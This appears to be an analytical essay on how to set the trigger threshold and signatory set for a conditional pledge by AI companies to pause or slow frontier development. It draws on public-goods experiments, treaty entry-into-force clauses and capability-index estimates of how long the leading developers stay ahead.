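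In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had groups of four play 20 rounds of a similar game. Players first said whether they were willing to take part. Those who were willing learned how many others were, then voted on whether to go ahead, which required a unanimous vote. With the same cost-to-benefit ratio of 2.5, three willing players would each have ended up with about 23.3 points instead of 20 if they went ahead, but they did so only 23% of the time. When all four were willing, they went ahead 69% of the time. In a version where each contribution was worth more, the rates were 37% for three willing players and 91% for four.

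Some of these rejections may have been tactical, since the same four people played together throughout. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) supports this with a later experiment on the same game. After a group of four rejected an agreement among three, the player who had stayed out joined in the next round 45% of the time. Many student groups refused to go ahead with three even though no written threshold required a fourth, which somewhat eases the earlier worry that three signatories would pause anyway without the fourth.

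McEvoy and colleagues found the same reluctance when groups chose their own threshold. They had 72 students play in groups of six, where each contribution cost the contributor 10 and earned every player about 4.5. Each group voted on how many members an agreement required, and players then decided whether to join while seeing how many others had joined. In half of the groups, every contribution produced a benefit, and agreements formed in 85% of rounds. In the other half, only the first three contributions did, so the best agreement had three members and three free riders, and agreements formed in only 47.5% of rounds.

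These groups chose a threshold of three 59 times but reached it only 28 times. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. These players may have hoped that three others would join.

The size of the reward can't explain this. Members of a three-person agreement each gained 13.5 − 10 = 3.5, and so did members of a six-person agreement, because the last three contributions were wasted. Groups whose members all had the same payoffs reached a threshold of six all 12 times they chose it, but reached a threshold of three in only 15 of 33 attempts. There were only three such groups, so a few stubborn individuals could have affected the result, but the difference is large.

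A low threshold can also make developers rush to opt out of the pledge. In *Not It*, McEvoy found that players opted out faster when free riding earned them more.

Communication helps a great deal with a partial threshold. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) offered small groups a public good that they would receive only if a set number of members contributed. Groups that could talk named exactly who would contribute, and they succeeded every time. Groups that couldn't talk failed 35% of the time, and slightly over half of those that succeeded had more contributors than they needed. Van de Kragt and colleagues think naming people works because each person named knows that the good depends on their contribution and that the others named are in the same position. "A, B, C and D" may therefore be a better condition for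 a pledge than "any four of the five", though it gives each of the four developers a veto.

The number of developers on the list matters as well as the fraction required. Detemple and Kosfeld compared groups of four, eight and twelve, keeping the profit from an agreement the same for any given share of members. Agreements formed in 39% of rounds in groups of four, 15% in groups of eight and 11% in groups of twelve. About a fifth of players always voted against agreements that included at least three-quarters of the group but not everyone. That share hardly changed with group size, but larger groups were more likely to contain at least one such player, and one was enough to block an agreement. A pledge that lists twenty developers can't sensibly require all of them, because even if each were 90% likely to sign, all twenty would do so only 12% of the time.

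### From students to companies

The students in these experiments earned between about €11 and €24 on average. They were anonymous, most of them had identical payoffs, and the software made sure that members contributed. They also had ten or twenty chances to learn from failure, whereas AI companies may get one or two. A drafter can't use the experiments to estimate how likely Google is to sign. They are better evidence that lowering a threshold reduces the willingness to join, sometimes by enough to cancel the benefit of lowering it.

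Companies may not share the students' dislike of free riders, since a board that cares only about profit should accept a gain of 2 even if an outsider gets 12. Economists often represent a dislike of coming off worse by subtracting α points for every point by which rivals are ahead on average. In the five-developer model, a pause of three leaves two outsiders each 10 ahead, which averages 5 over a signatory's four rivals. The signatory's result is then 2 − 5α, so it would prefer no pause if α is above 0.4. In a pause of four, the result is 6 − 2.5α, and α would have to exceed 2.4. Signatories who dislike free riders enough to reject a pause of three could therefore still accept a pause of four.

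Companies have a commercial reason to act as if they shared this dislike, because outsiders can take their customers. If a signatory loses 1 for each outsider, as in the earlier example, it only breaks even in a pause of three but gains 5 in a pause of four. The laboratory evidence against low thresholds therefore probably applies to AI companies too, even if their boards take less offense at outsiders than the students did.

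The high failure rate under unanimity may carry over less well to AI companies. Some students presumably refused by mistake or out of curiosity, which is less likely at a company whose lawyers have read the pledge. But many people can stop a company from joining, including its board, investors and government.

### Slowing down in steps

A pledge with a single threshold produces either a full pause or no slowdown. A stepped pledge starts with a mild slowdown by a small group, and the slowdown deepens with each new signatory. This can work if developers give up little in the first cuts. A developer would presumably rather drop its least promising training run than its main one.

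Suppose a developer that slows by a fraction e loses 10e², while every developer gains 4e from the slowdown. With a full pause (e = 1), the developer still loses 10 and everyone gains 4, but if it slows by half, it loses only 2.5 and everyone gains 2. If k developers slow equally, each gets a net 4ke − 10e², which is highest when e = k/5. So with two members each slows by 40%, and with three each slows by 60%. The table assumes that outsiders don't slow at all.

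| Signatories | Slowdown by each | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Gain to the last developer from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 60% | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 80% | 6.4 | 12.8 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 100% | 10 | – | −2.8 |

Two developers that would each lose 2 from a full pause now gain 1.6. A third also gains by joining, because the first two slow down further in response. A fourth would lose 0.8 by joining, so the group stops growing at three. The total gain is then about 25, half of what a full pause by everyone would bring.

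Whether a stepped pledge does better than a full pause depends on how many developers are willing to pause. If each is 90% likely to be willing, and willing developers join until there are three, the stepped pledge has an expected total gain of about 25, compared with 32.8 for a full pause with a threshold of four. At 70%, both have an expected gain of about 23. At 50%, the stepped pledge gains about 17 and the full pause about 8, so a stepped pledge suits groups in which real opposition is common.

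Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested agreements of this type with groups of ten students, whose costs also rose faster the more they contributed. In one version, members' obligations grew with each new member, in the proportion that was best for the members as a group. Theory predicted three members, and the average was 3.5. Over the whole experiment, contributions were no higher than in groups with no agreement.

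Dannenberg and colleagues then cut the obligations in half, which in theory should have allowed groups of up to six, but only 3.2 students joined on average. Asking for less does not seem to attract more members by itself. Membership rose to 5.1 when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal applied to everyone, and average contributions were about a fifth higher than with the full obligations. But Detemple and Kosfeld cite a 2014 article by Dannenberg's team as evidence that letting members choose a minimum doesn't improve on full obligations in groups of ten, so a drafter shouldn't rely on that advantage.

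A drafter could get past three members by combining steps with a threshold. Suppose the first three stay at 60% until both remaining developers have signed, and neither of those two has to slow until the other signs. Each of the two gets 7.2 by staying out and 10 by completing the full pause. Because the full pause requires both signatures, each gains 2.8 by signing if the other does, and loses nothing if the other refuses.

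Gerber and colleagues tried the opposite order, starting with the demanding threshold and relaxing it after a failure. Students were less willing to join in the first stage than when unanimity was the only option, presumably because they knew a second chance was coming. Overall contributions were not significantly lower than under unanimity, so a fallback isn't disastrous. It would probably do less harm if the drafter didn't reveal it until the first attempt had failed.

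### Letting each developer name its own number

A conditional-contribution mechanism does not need a single threshold. Each developer states the minimum number of participants, including itself, that it requires to pause. The pause then covers the largest group in which every member's condition is met.

Suppose developer A states three, B and C state four, D states five, and E refuses outright. An administrator starts with all five and removes E. That leaves four, too few for D. Removing D leaves three, too few for B and C. Removing them leaves only A, which requires three, so nobody pauses. If D had stated four, A, B, C and D would all have paused.

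Developers don't have to agree on m beforehand, and a cautious company can join without dictating terms to the others. But low numbers allow free riding again. If everyone states three, any one developer can refuse, leave the other four to pause, and be 6 better off. If everyone states five, a refusal ends the pause and leaves the refuser 10 worse off. So developers that want a full pause have a reason to state high numbers, and one of them may overestimate what its rivals will accept. Running the mechanism more than once would help, because after a near miss D could see that a lower number would have been enough.

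### A procedure for choosing the number

For a pledge with one threshold, a drafter could proceed as follows.

1. Work out the minimum viable coalition, counting the customers its members would lose to outsiders, and set the threshold no lower.
2. Start from all the developers on the list and ask which of them would refuse even if their refusal stopped the pause. Subtract only those.
3. Estimate how likely each remaining developer is to be willing. With five similar developers, keep unanimity if the figure is above about 90%, and otherwise allow for one refusal. Allow for two only if about half of them are likely to refuse.
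4. Recalculate if the developers are unequal. A threshold of four has little value if the missing fifth developer can do most of what the others have stopped doing.
5. Set a deadline, and make sure that signatories are not planning to pause anyway if they fall one short.

If real opposition is too common for any number to work well, a stepped pledge is the better choice.

Too few signatures by the deadline could mean the threshold was too high or too low. One can tell which by asking each company that stayed out whether it would sign if its signature were the last one required. If a company would still refuse, and the remaining companies would be better off pausing without it, the threshold was too high. If several companies would sign as the last one required, but none did when others could have taken their place, the threshold was too low.

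A pledge can also take effect with a threshold that is too low. The clearest sign is that exactly the required number of companies join, while others praise the pause and keep training. When students needed only three members for an agreement, they were less likely to join in the round after one that had left someone out. A company that has paused while a free rider kept training may likewise insist on a higher threshold next time.

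## How treaties word the same condition

Governments have written conditions like these into treaties for decades. A treaty's entry-into-force clause specifies which countries must ratify it (formally consent to be bound) before it binds any of them. Almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Anyone drafting a pledge can draw on the wording of these clauses, which have been in use long enough for their faults to show.

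Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty with no clause on when it takes effect does so only once every state that negotiated it has consented. According to a United Nations handbook on the closing articles of treaties, this default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Governments instead require a minimum number of ratifications, give some ratifications more weight than others, or name some of the countries that must ratify.

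### Counting ratifications

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect "90 days after the fiftieth instrument of ratification, acceptance, approval or accession". An instrument is the document by which a state gives its consent, and the four nouns name different ways of giving it. Governments adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017. Honduras became the fiftieth country to ratify in October 2020, as the newspaper Dawn reported, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, three and a half years after adoption.

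The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, was to enter into force 120 days after its sixtieth ratification. It was adopted on 19 June 2023 and entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. Recent environmental agreements have taken an average of four years from signature to entry into force, according to IDDRI's *The high seas biodiversity treaty*, but this one took two years and four months.

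The UN handbook explains that requiring many countries to join before a treaty takes effect is meant to ensure broad acceptance. Such a requirement doesn't guarantee that any particular country will take part. No country with nuclear weapons was among the fifty that brought the nuclear ban into force, and Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, ruled out signing. For AI, the equivalent would be a pause that begins once fifty companies have signed, none of which trains frontier models.

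The ban's supporters may have been content with that. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the treaty to a group of states without nuclear weapons. If the treaty had required the nuclear powers to ratify, they could have blocked it by doing nothing.

### Adding a weight

To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from parties representing "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption of the controlled substances". The consumption threshold prevented a group of small users from binding themselves while the large ones continued as before. Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

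Article 16, which contains this clause, also set that January date in advance. If the parties had not met the conditions by then, the protocol would have taken effect 90 days after they did. The 1986 base year was sensible because it was already over, so no country could change its weight by buying more or less. But the protocol never defined "estimated global consumption". According to the UN handbook, the Secretary-General, as depositary (the official who holds the treaty and counts ratifications), could announce its entry into force only after the parties' own figures confirmed that they had passed two-thirds.

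The Paris Agreement on climate change avoided that problem. To take effect, it needed 55 parties accounting for "at least an estimated 55 % of total global greenhouse gas emissions" to join, and the UN's climate secretariat published the emissions shares to use in the count, as Scoop's *Bringing the Paris Agreement into Force* records. Governments adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015 and met both conditions by 5 October 2016, and it took effect on 4 November.

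The 55% condition mattered more than the number of parties. China and the United States accounted for about 38% of the emissions on the secretariat's list, which nearly gave them a joint veto, although the clause names neither country. If both had stayed out, countries with almost nine-tenths of the remaining emissions would have had to join to meet the condition.

The Hong Kong Convention, which sets safety and environmental standards for scrapping ships, shows how a weighted clause can go wrong. Governments adopted it in May 2009, and it entered into force on 26 June 2025, sixteen years later. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* lists its conditions:

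- at least 15 states;
- at least 40% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage;
- among those same states, enough recycling capacity to scrap 3% of their combined fleet in a year.

The tonnage and recycling conditions bring in both the countries that register ships and those that take them apart. But the required recycling capacity rises whenever a country with a large fleet joins. Bangladesh and Liberia completed the conditions by joining on the same day in June 2023. By then, 22 states had ratified, with recycling capacity equal to 3.31% of their fleet, according to the ship inspection company Bureau Veritas. Its figures imply a combined fleet of about 720 million tons. If a country with another 75 million tons and no scrapyards had joined first, the capacity would have fallen just short of the required 3%. A pledge could have the same fault if it required an auditor with staff in proportion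 to the signatories' computing power, because each large company that signed would make the condition harder to meet.

Two smaller rules are worth copying. Under both the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, a ratification by the European Union (or its predecessor) doesn't count in addition to those of its member states. A pledge needs the same rule for parent companies and their subsidiaries. In a 1984 European air pollution protocol, only ratifications from within Europe counted towards the required nineteen, so early ratifications by Canada and the United States didn't affect the count. A pledge could likewise let a small developer sign without helping to trigger the pause.

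### Naming the parties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons could enter into force only after ratification by its three named depositaries, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and by "forty other States signatory to this Treaty". It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. This condition kept the treaty from binding other states to give up nuclear weapons before the two superpowers had joined, or binding the three depositaries when few other states had joined.

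China and France had also tested nuclear weapons by 1968, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry-into-force clause didn't name them. Both stayed out of the treaty until 1992. If it had required their ratification, it would probably have taken more than twenty years to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force.

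The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed ratification only by its three original parties, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, to take effect. They signed it in August, and it was in force by 10 October.

### Does the wording explain the speed?

According to the UN handbook, requiring particular kinds of states to ratify normally delays a treaty's entry into force. If each country would ratify on the same date whatever the clause, an extra condition could only cause delay. But a condition can make countries more willing to ratify, just as a higher threshold can make developers more willing to sign.

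| Treaty | Condition | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban | 50 states | 3 years 6 months |
| High Seas | 60 states | 2 years 7 months |
| Law of the Sea | 60 states | About 12 years |
| Montreal | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | 15 months |
| Paris | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | 11 months |
| Hong Kong | 15 states, with tonnage and recycling conditions | 16 years |
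| Non-Proliferation | 3 named states and 40 others | 20 months |
| 1963 test ban | 3 named states | 2 months |

The form of the clause explains little of this variation. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the High Seas Treaty both needed sixty ratifications, but the first took more than four times as long as the second. The treaties with weighted clauses include both the slowest in the table and one of the fastest.

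These eight treaties are a small, hand-picked sample, and governments don't choose clauses at random. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), a student paper, sorted 74 treaties by whether they required only a number of ratifications or also required particular states or groups to ratify. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties required particular states or groups, compared with all six trade agreements. Nearly all the security treaties with this requirement dealt with nuclear weapons. Diallo argues that a government loses little when another government mistreats its own citizens, so it has less reason to wait for particular partners. AI companies care a great deal about which rivals stop, so a clause that sets only a number is probably the wrong model for them.

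How much a treaty requires of its members probably affects how quickly it takes effect more than the form of the clause does, but it can't be the whole explanation. The nuclear ban and the Paris Agreement took effect quickly, perhaps because they required little. None of the ban's first fifty members had nuclear weapons, and the Paris Agreement lets each government set its own target. But the Montreal Protocol required real cuts and had a demanding trigger, and it still took effect in fifteen months.

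In the five-developer model, exactly the required number sign, because any further signatory would lose 6. The High Seas Treaty, by contrast, needed 60 parties and had 83 on the day it took effect. The Paris Agreement needed 55 and had 194 by January 2026, according to UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement*. Most of these countries evidently didn't see joining as a sacrifice they could avoid once enough others had joined, though some may have joined to get a vote at the treaty's meetings. The speed at which these treaties gained parties is therefore weak evidence that a pause that required sacrifice would attract signatures quickly.

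The Hong Kong Convention may be a better guide, because scrapyards have to pay for safer working conditions. Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention* describes ratification as moving "at a snail's pace". The European Union brought in its own rules in 2013, a decade before enough countries had ratified the convention. Governments might likewise bring in their own rules if a pledge to pause AI development stalled.

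International cocoa agreements needed enough producers and consumers to join before they could fully enter into force. The 2001 agreement required exporting countries with 80% of the listed exports and importing countries with 60% of the listed imports. By the time of the UN handbook, five of the six agreements since 1972 had never fully entered into force. Governments used a fallback that let those who had ratified apply the agreement among themselves, as they decided to do with the 2001 agreement in London in 2003. A pledge that required both American and Chinese companies to join would face the same difficulty. Copying the fallback would also weaken each side's reason to sign, because it could expect the other to pause without it.

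### What binds before the trigger

Years can pass before a treaty receives its last ratification, and in the meantime the Vienna Convention places a few obligations on states that have signed or ratified the treaty. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, identifies two mechanisms for covering this interim period.

Article 18 requires a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty begins at signature and lasts until the state makes clear that it won't join. For a state that has already ratified, it lasts until the treaty takes effect, provided that this "is not unduly delayed". The duty is much weaker than compliance. For example, two countries that agree to return each other's looted paintings may keep them until the treaty takes effect, but may not destroy them.

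Article 25 allows provisional application, in which states start following a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. The treaty can provide for this, or the negotiating states can agree to it separately. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines lets any state declare, when it ratifies, that it will follow the central prohibitions immediately. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a state can stop provisional application by giving notice.

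Article 24 makes unanimity the default rule. A clause on how to count ratifications has to apply before there are enough of them to bring the rest of the treaty into force, so under Article 24(4) provisions of this kind apply from the adoption of the text.

The Convention covers treaties between states, so a pledge between AI companies would have to include its own versions of these rules. The counting rules, and the auditor's authority to apply them, should bind each company from the day it signs. A clause modelled on Article 18 could forbid signatories from rushing through their largest training runs before the pause begins. Provisional application would let a company start early, for instance by pacing its work, without losing the right to resume if too few rivals signed.

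### A pledge among US states

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a conditional promise among US states. A body of 538 electors chooses the president, and each state decides how to appoint its share. Members promise to appoint electors who support whichever candidate wins the most votes nationwide. The promise binds them only once states "cumulatively possessing a majority of the electoral votes" have passed the compact into law. Until then, members appoint electors as before, so they give up very little by joining early.

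States have been joining the compact since 2007. Lopez (2026) reported in *Virginia joins a national effort* that Virginia became the latest member in April. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia now belong, with 222 of the 270 electoral votes needed, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*.

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won full control of five states outside the compact: Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada. National Popular Vote (2026), which campaigns for the compact, believes these states could complete it in 2027. They have 61 electoral votes, and the compact needs 48 more. If no other states join, either Pennsylvania, with 19 votes, or Michigan, with 15, could block it by refusing. Democratic control doesn't guarantee that a state will join. Nevada's legislature passed the compact in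 2019, but a Democratic governor vetoed it.

The most useful words for a drafter in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact may be "in substantially the same form". Companies like to write their own commitments, and if six developers each publish a slightly different promise, someone has to decide which ones count toward the threshold. The compact also governs a presidential election only if its members still hold a majority of the electoral votes on 20 July of that year. A pledge could similarly require the auditor to recount the signatories on the day the pause is due to start, in case one has sold its AI business since signing.

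Using these texts, a drafter could word the trigger like this:

> This pledge takes effect 30 days after four of the developers listed in Annex A, including B and C, have deposited it with the auditor in substantially the same form. A parent company and its subsidiaries count as one developer.

The combination of names and a number follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the thirty days follow the Paris Agreement.

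### Where companies differ from states

States rarely vanish, merge or appear, so a treaty's list of named states is likely to last, whereas the White House's list of AI signatories lasted about two months. A base year would also go out of date quickly. The Montreal Protocol's 1986 figures were still a fair guide in 1989 to who used the chemicals, but a three-year-old ranking of AI developers would be of little use. Annex A would need rules for replacing a listed company that also prevent a signatory from escaping its pledge through a sale or merger.

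Treaties are also slow by the standards of AI. Even the Paris Agreement took eleven months to enter into force after its adoption, nearly three times the four-month lead that Epoch AI found for the best closed models over the best open ones. The Hong Kong Convention's 24-month wait after its conditions were met is six times that lead. Negotiations take more time still. Governments talked for nearly two decades before adopting the High Seas Treaty, and talks on the 1963 test ban began in 1955. Companies can move faster because they don't need a parliament's approval, but a leading developer may still lose its lead while it waits for enough rivals to sign.

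With nearly 200 countries in the world, a treaty that requires sixty ratifications can take effect even if more than a hundred countries refuse, but a pledge that requires four of six developers can take effect only if no more than two refuse. The 1963 test ban, with three original parties, is closer in scale to an AI pledge than any treaty that requires fifty ratifications.

Ratification is the hardest part of a treaty for companies to reproduce. A government usually signs a treaty first and ratifies it later, often after a public vote in the legislature and sometimes after changing its own laws. By the time it ratifies, other governments have good evidence that it means to comply, and reversing course is likely to be slow and visible. A company's board can approve a pledge in an afternoon and abandon it just as quickly, as Anthropic did with its earlier safety commitment in February 2026.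 A published board resolution or a shareholder vote would be more convincing than a blog post, but the same people could reverse either. A contract that the other signatories could enforce in court would come closer to ratification, if competition law allowed it.

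## Deciding which developers count

The five developers in the model were identical, so only their number mattered, but real developers differ widely. In September 2026, Nvidia's best model was nearly a year and a half behind the leading one on Epoch AI's index, so a pledge that counts Nvidia's signature the same as OpenAI's could start a pause that achieves very little. To decide whether a developer belongs in the trigger set, a drafter can ask how much of the pause's benefit would remain if that developer kept developing AI.

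The Internet Governance Project (2026) takes the most pessimistic view, arguing that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. If so, a pledge has to count every developer in the world, and one among a few companies cannot work.

A milder view is that each outsider removes a share of the benefit. In the five-developer model, a pause by four gives everyone a benefit of 16 instead of 20, so one outsider reduces the benefit by a fifth. This view fits risks that grow with the number of powerful models in use, such as cyberattacks. The drafter would then want to include developers that together do most AI development, and could omit a small one without losing much of the benefit.

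A pledge may need to count only the developers near the lead. If the pause is meant to delay the first system with some dangerous ability, a developer that hasn't joined and is a year behind the leaders can't undermine it for about a year.

Which of these views is right depends largely on how long the pause is meant to last. Almost any well-funded outsider could catch up during a ten-year pause, which would make the Internet Governance Project roughly right, but most couldn't in six months. So a reasonable rule is to include a developer in the trigger set if it could catch up with the paused companies before the pause is due to end.

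### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the outsiders trail the leaders by G points on a capability index, and both groups normally advance r points a year. If the leaders stop completely, the outsiders draw level after G/r years. If the leaders slow to a fraction f of their normal speed, the gap closes at r − fr points a year, so the outsiders draw level after G/(r(1 − f)) years. With G = 7 and r = 14, that takes six months if the leaders stop and a year if they slow to half speed.

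The slowdown lasts longer than a pause but doesn't cause more delay. In a year at half speed, the leaders gain 7 points instead of 14, which leaves them six months behind where they would have been, the same as after a six-month pause. Whatever the speed, the greatest possible delay is G/r, the lead converted into time.

Epoch AI found that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The table uses the index's scores from 1 September 2026 to show how long each company would take to reach Anthropic's level if Anthropic stopped.

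| Company | Best model | Score | Months to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
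| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 16.6 |

On these figures, a pause by Anthropic and OpenAI would last 4.4 months before Moonshot caught up. Adding Google, xAI and Meta wouldn't extend it, because Moonshot would still catch up first. If Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek joined as well, Z.ai would be the next to catch up, after nine months.

Such figures are risky to rely on. Google's score rose from 157 to 166 by October, so if Anthropic and OpenAI had paused on 1 September, Google would have passed them within two months, not the 4.6 months the formula gives. The index covers only released models, and Google presumably had a much better one in preparation.

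Anthropic has since reached 174. That puts it 14 months ahead of Kimi K3's July score, but Moonshot has probably improved since then. If Moonshot has gained 14 points a year, it would have been at about 162 in November, ten months behind. Even ten months may overstate Anthropic's lead. Anthropic gained 11.5 points between June and November, twice the usual rate, and if the outsiders can now advance that fast, they could close a 12-point gap in about five months. A drafter should therefore plan on a lead of four or five months over the best Chinese companies, though it may be longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

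### What the index can miss

The scores are estimates. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3, so the ranges overlap slightly. Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Between its May and September datasets, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7, while that of Meta's first Muse Spark model fell from 155.1 to 152.6. Each change equals about two months of progress, although neither model had changed. A pledge that refers to the index should specify which version to use and when the auditor will read it.

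The number of months that a gap in points represents also depends on the method used. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were eight points, or four months, behind. It counted a model as having caught up once it was no longer significantly worse than the older closed model. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag was six months. The formula gives almost seven. So Google's eight-point gap to Anthropic this autumn could represent four to seven months.

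Which developers count also depends on the choice of tests. According to *How far behind are open models?*, open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A developer that trains hard for the public tests will look closer to the lead than it is. There are also no September scores for ByteDance or Tencent, but a missing score doesn't mean that a company is far behind.

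Other measures suggest an even smaller gap between the two countries. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April that the American lead might be only three to six months, according to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026). These claims may conflict less than they seem to, because Kimi K3's score was also about 3% below Claude Fable 5's, and at the usual rate that difference takes more than four months to make up.

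### Outsiders don't keep a steady speed

The formula assumes that outsiders keep advancing at the frontier's usual rate. A company that can buy computing power quickly may advance faster. Meta's best score rose from 133.0 in April 2025 to 152.6 a year later, which halved its distance from the leading model. At that speed, Meta would close its September gap in 4.5 months if the leaders stopped completely, instead of the 6.3 months the formula gives. If the leaders continued at half speed, it would take 7 months instead of 12.5.

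A pause could speed outsiders up further, since the paused companies would need fewer new chips and might rent out the ones they have. A pledge could forbid signatories from supplying outsiders with computing power. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of chips. Nvidia would therefore have a role in the pledge, and because its chips matter far more than its models, its most useful promise would be about whom it sells to.

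A pause could also slow outsiders down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces itself and those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If half of an outsider's 14 points a year came from American progress and would stop if that progress did, a seven-point lead would last a year in a full pause instead of six months.

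*America First* makes a similar argument about Kimi K3, which it describes as borrowing from American models, and concludes that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere. But an outsider can keep distilling a paused company's released models until it has nearly caught up and has little left to copy. Distillation therefore makes catching up easier than overtaking. To get the extra time, the paused companies would have to block distillation, which tilmanr and Schaeffer consider one of the more fixable sources of Chinese progress.

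### Amodei's limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the same reasoning to whole countries in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued for a slower pace, not a pause, but the same limit applies to both. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slow down by more than that, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

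In the formula, the limit is G/r. A five-month lead is too short for Amodei's own plan, because he writes that an extra "year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. American companies would need a larger lead first, or Chinese companies would have to slow down too. Amodei supports both tighter export controls on chips and talks with China, which makes sense given these figures.

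Berkowitz also reports the opposing view of David Sacks, a former Trump official, that slowing down simply lets adversaries catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. This disagreement is largely about how much of the lead is worth giving up. With a gap of 5.2 points, a government that wants to keep a two-point margin can pause for less than three months.

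### Ways to define the set

The simplest method is a fixed list, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Everyone can see who counts, but whoever writes the list can choose convenient rivals. A company might ask to be left off so it can keep training, or to be added so it can gain a veto. A signatory could also move its work to a new company that isn't on the list. The White House's list of six companies would matter more if Washington made the accord binding, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports it was considering. But that list includes the chipmaker Nvidia, so a pledge requiring four of the six could take effect with Nvidia, Meta, xAI and Anthropic while OpenAI and Google kept training.

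A pledge can avoid naming companies by using a capability test, such as one that covers every developer within a set number of points of the top score. On 1 September, a small change in that number would have made a large difference to which developers were covered.

| Maximum distance from the top score | Companies covered |
|---|---|
| 5 points | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 6 points | Those two, Google and Moonshot |
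| 7 points | Those four, Alibaba and xAI |
| 8 points | Those six, DeepSeek and Meta |

With a limit of five points, the test would have left out Google a few weeks before its score jumped to 166. A developer can also avoid qualifying by not releasing its best model, or qualify too easily by training for the benchmarks. A secret test would be harder to train for. The Internet Governance Project describes a June 2026 order directing American agencies to develop a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". However, a Chinese company could not check the results, and might reasonably suspect that Washington had chosen the test to favor American companies.

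A test based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is probably worse, although it looks more objective. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. DeepSeek used less than a hundredth of that to train a model that was released five months later and scored within a point of Grok 4. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but missed DeepSeek's model and GPT-5, which scored higher than either. Epoch AI has no estimate for many closed models. A developer could also stay below a limit by splitting a training run into parts, or by distilling another company's model, which needs much less compute.

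Compute is a poor way to identify signatories' rivals, but it can still be useful for limiting what signatories do, since an auditor can look at their chips and records.

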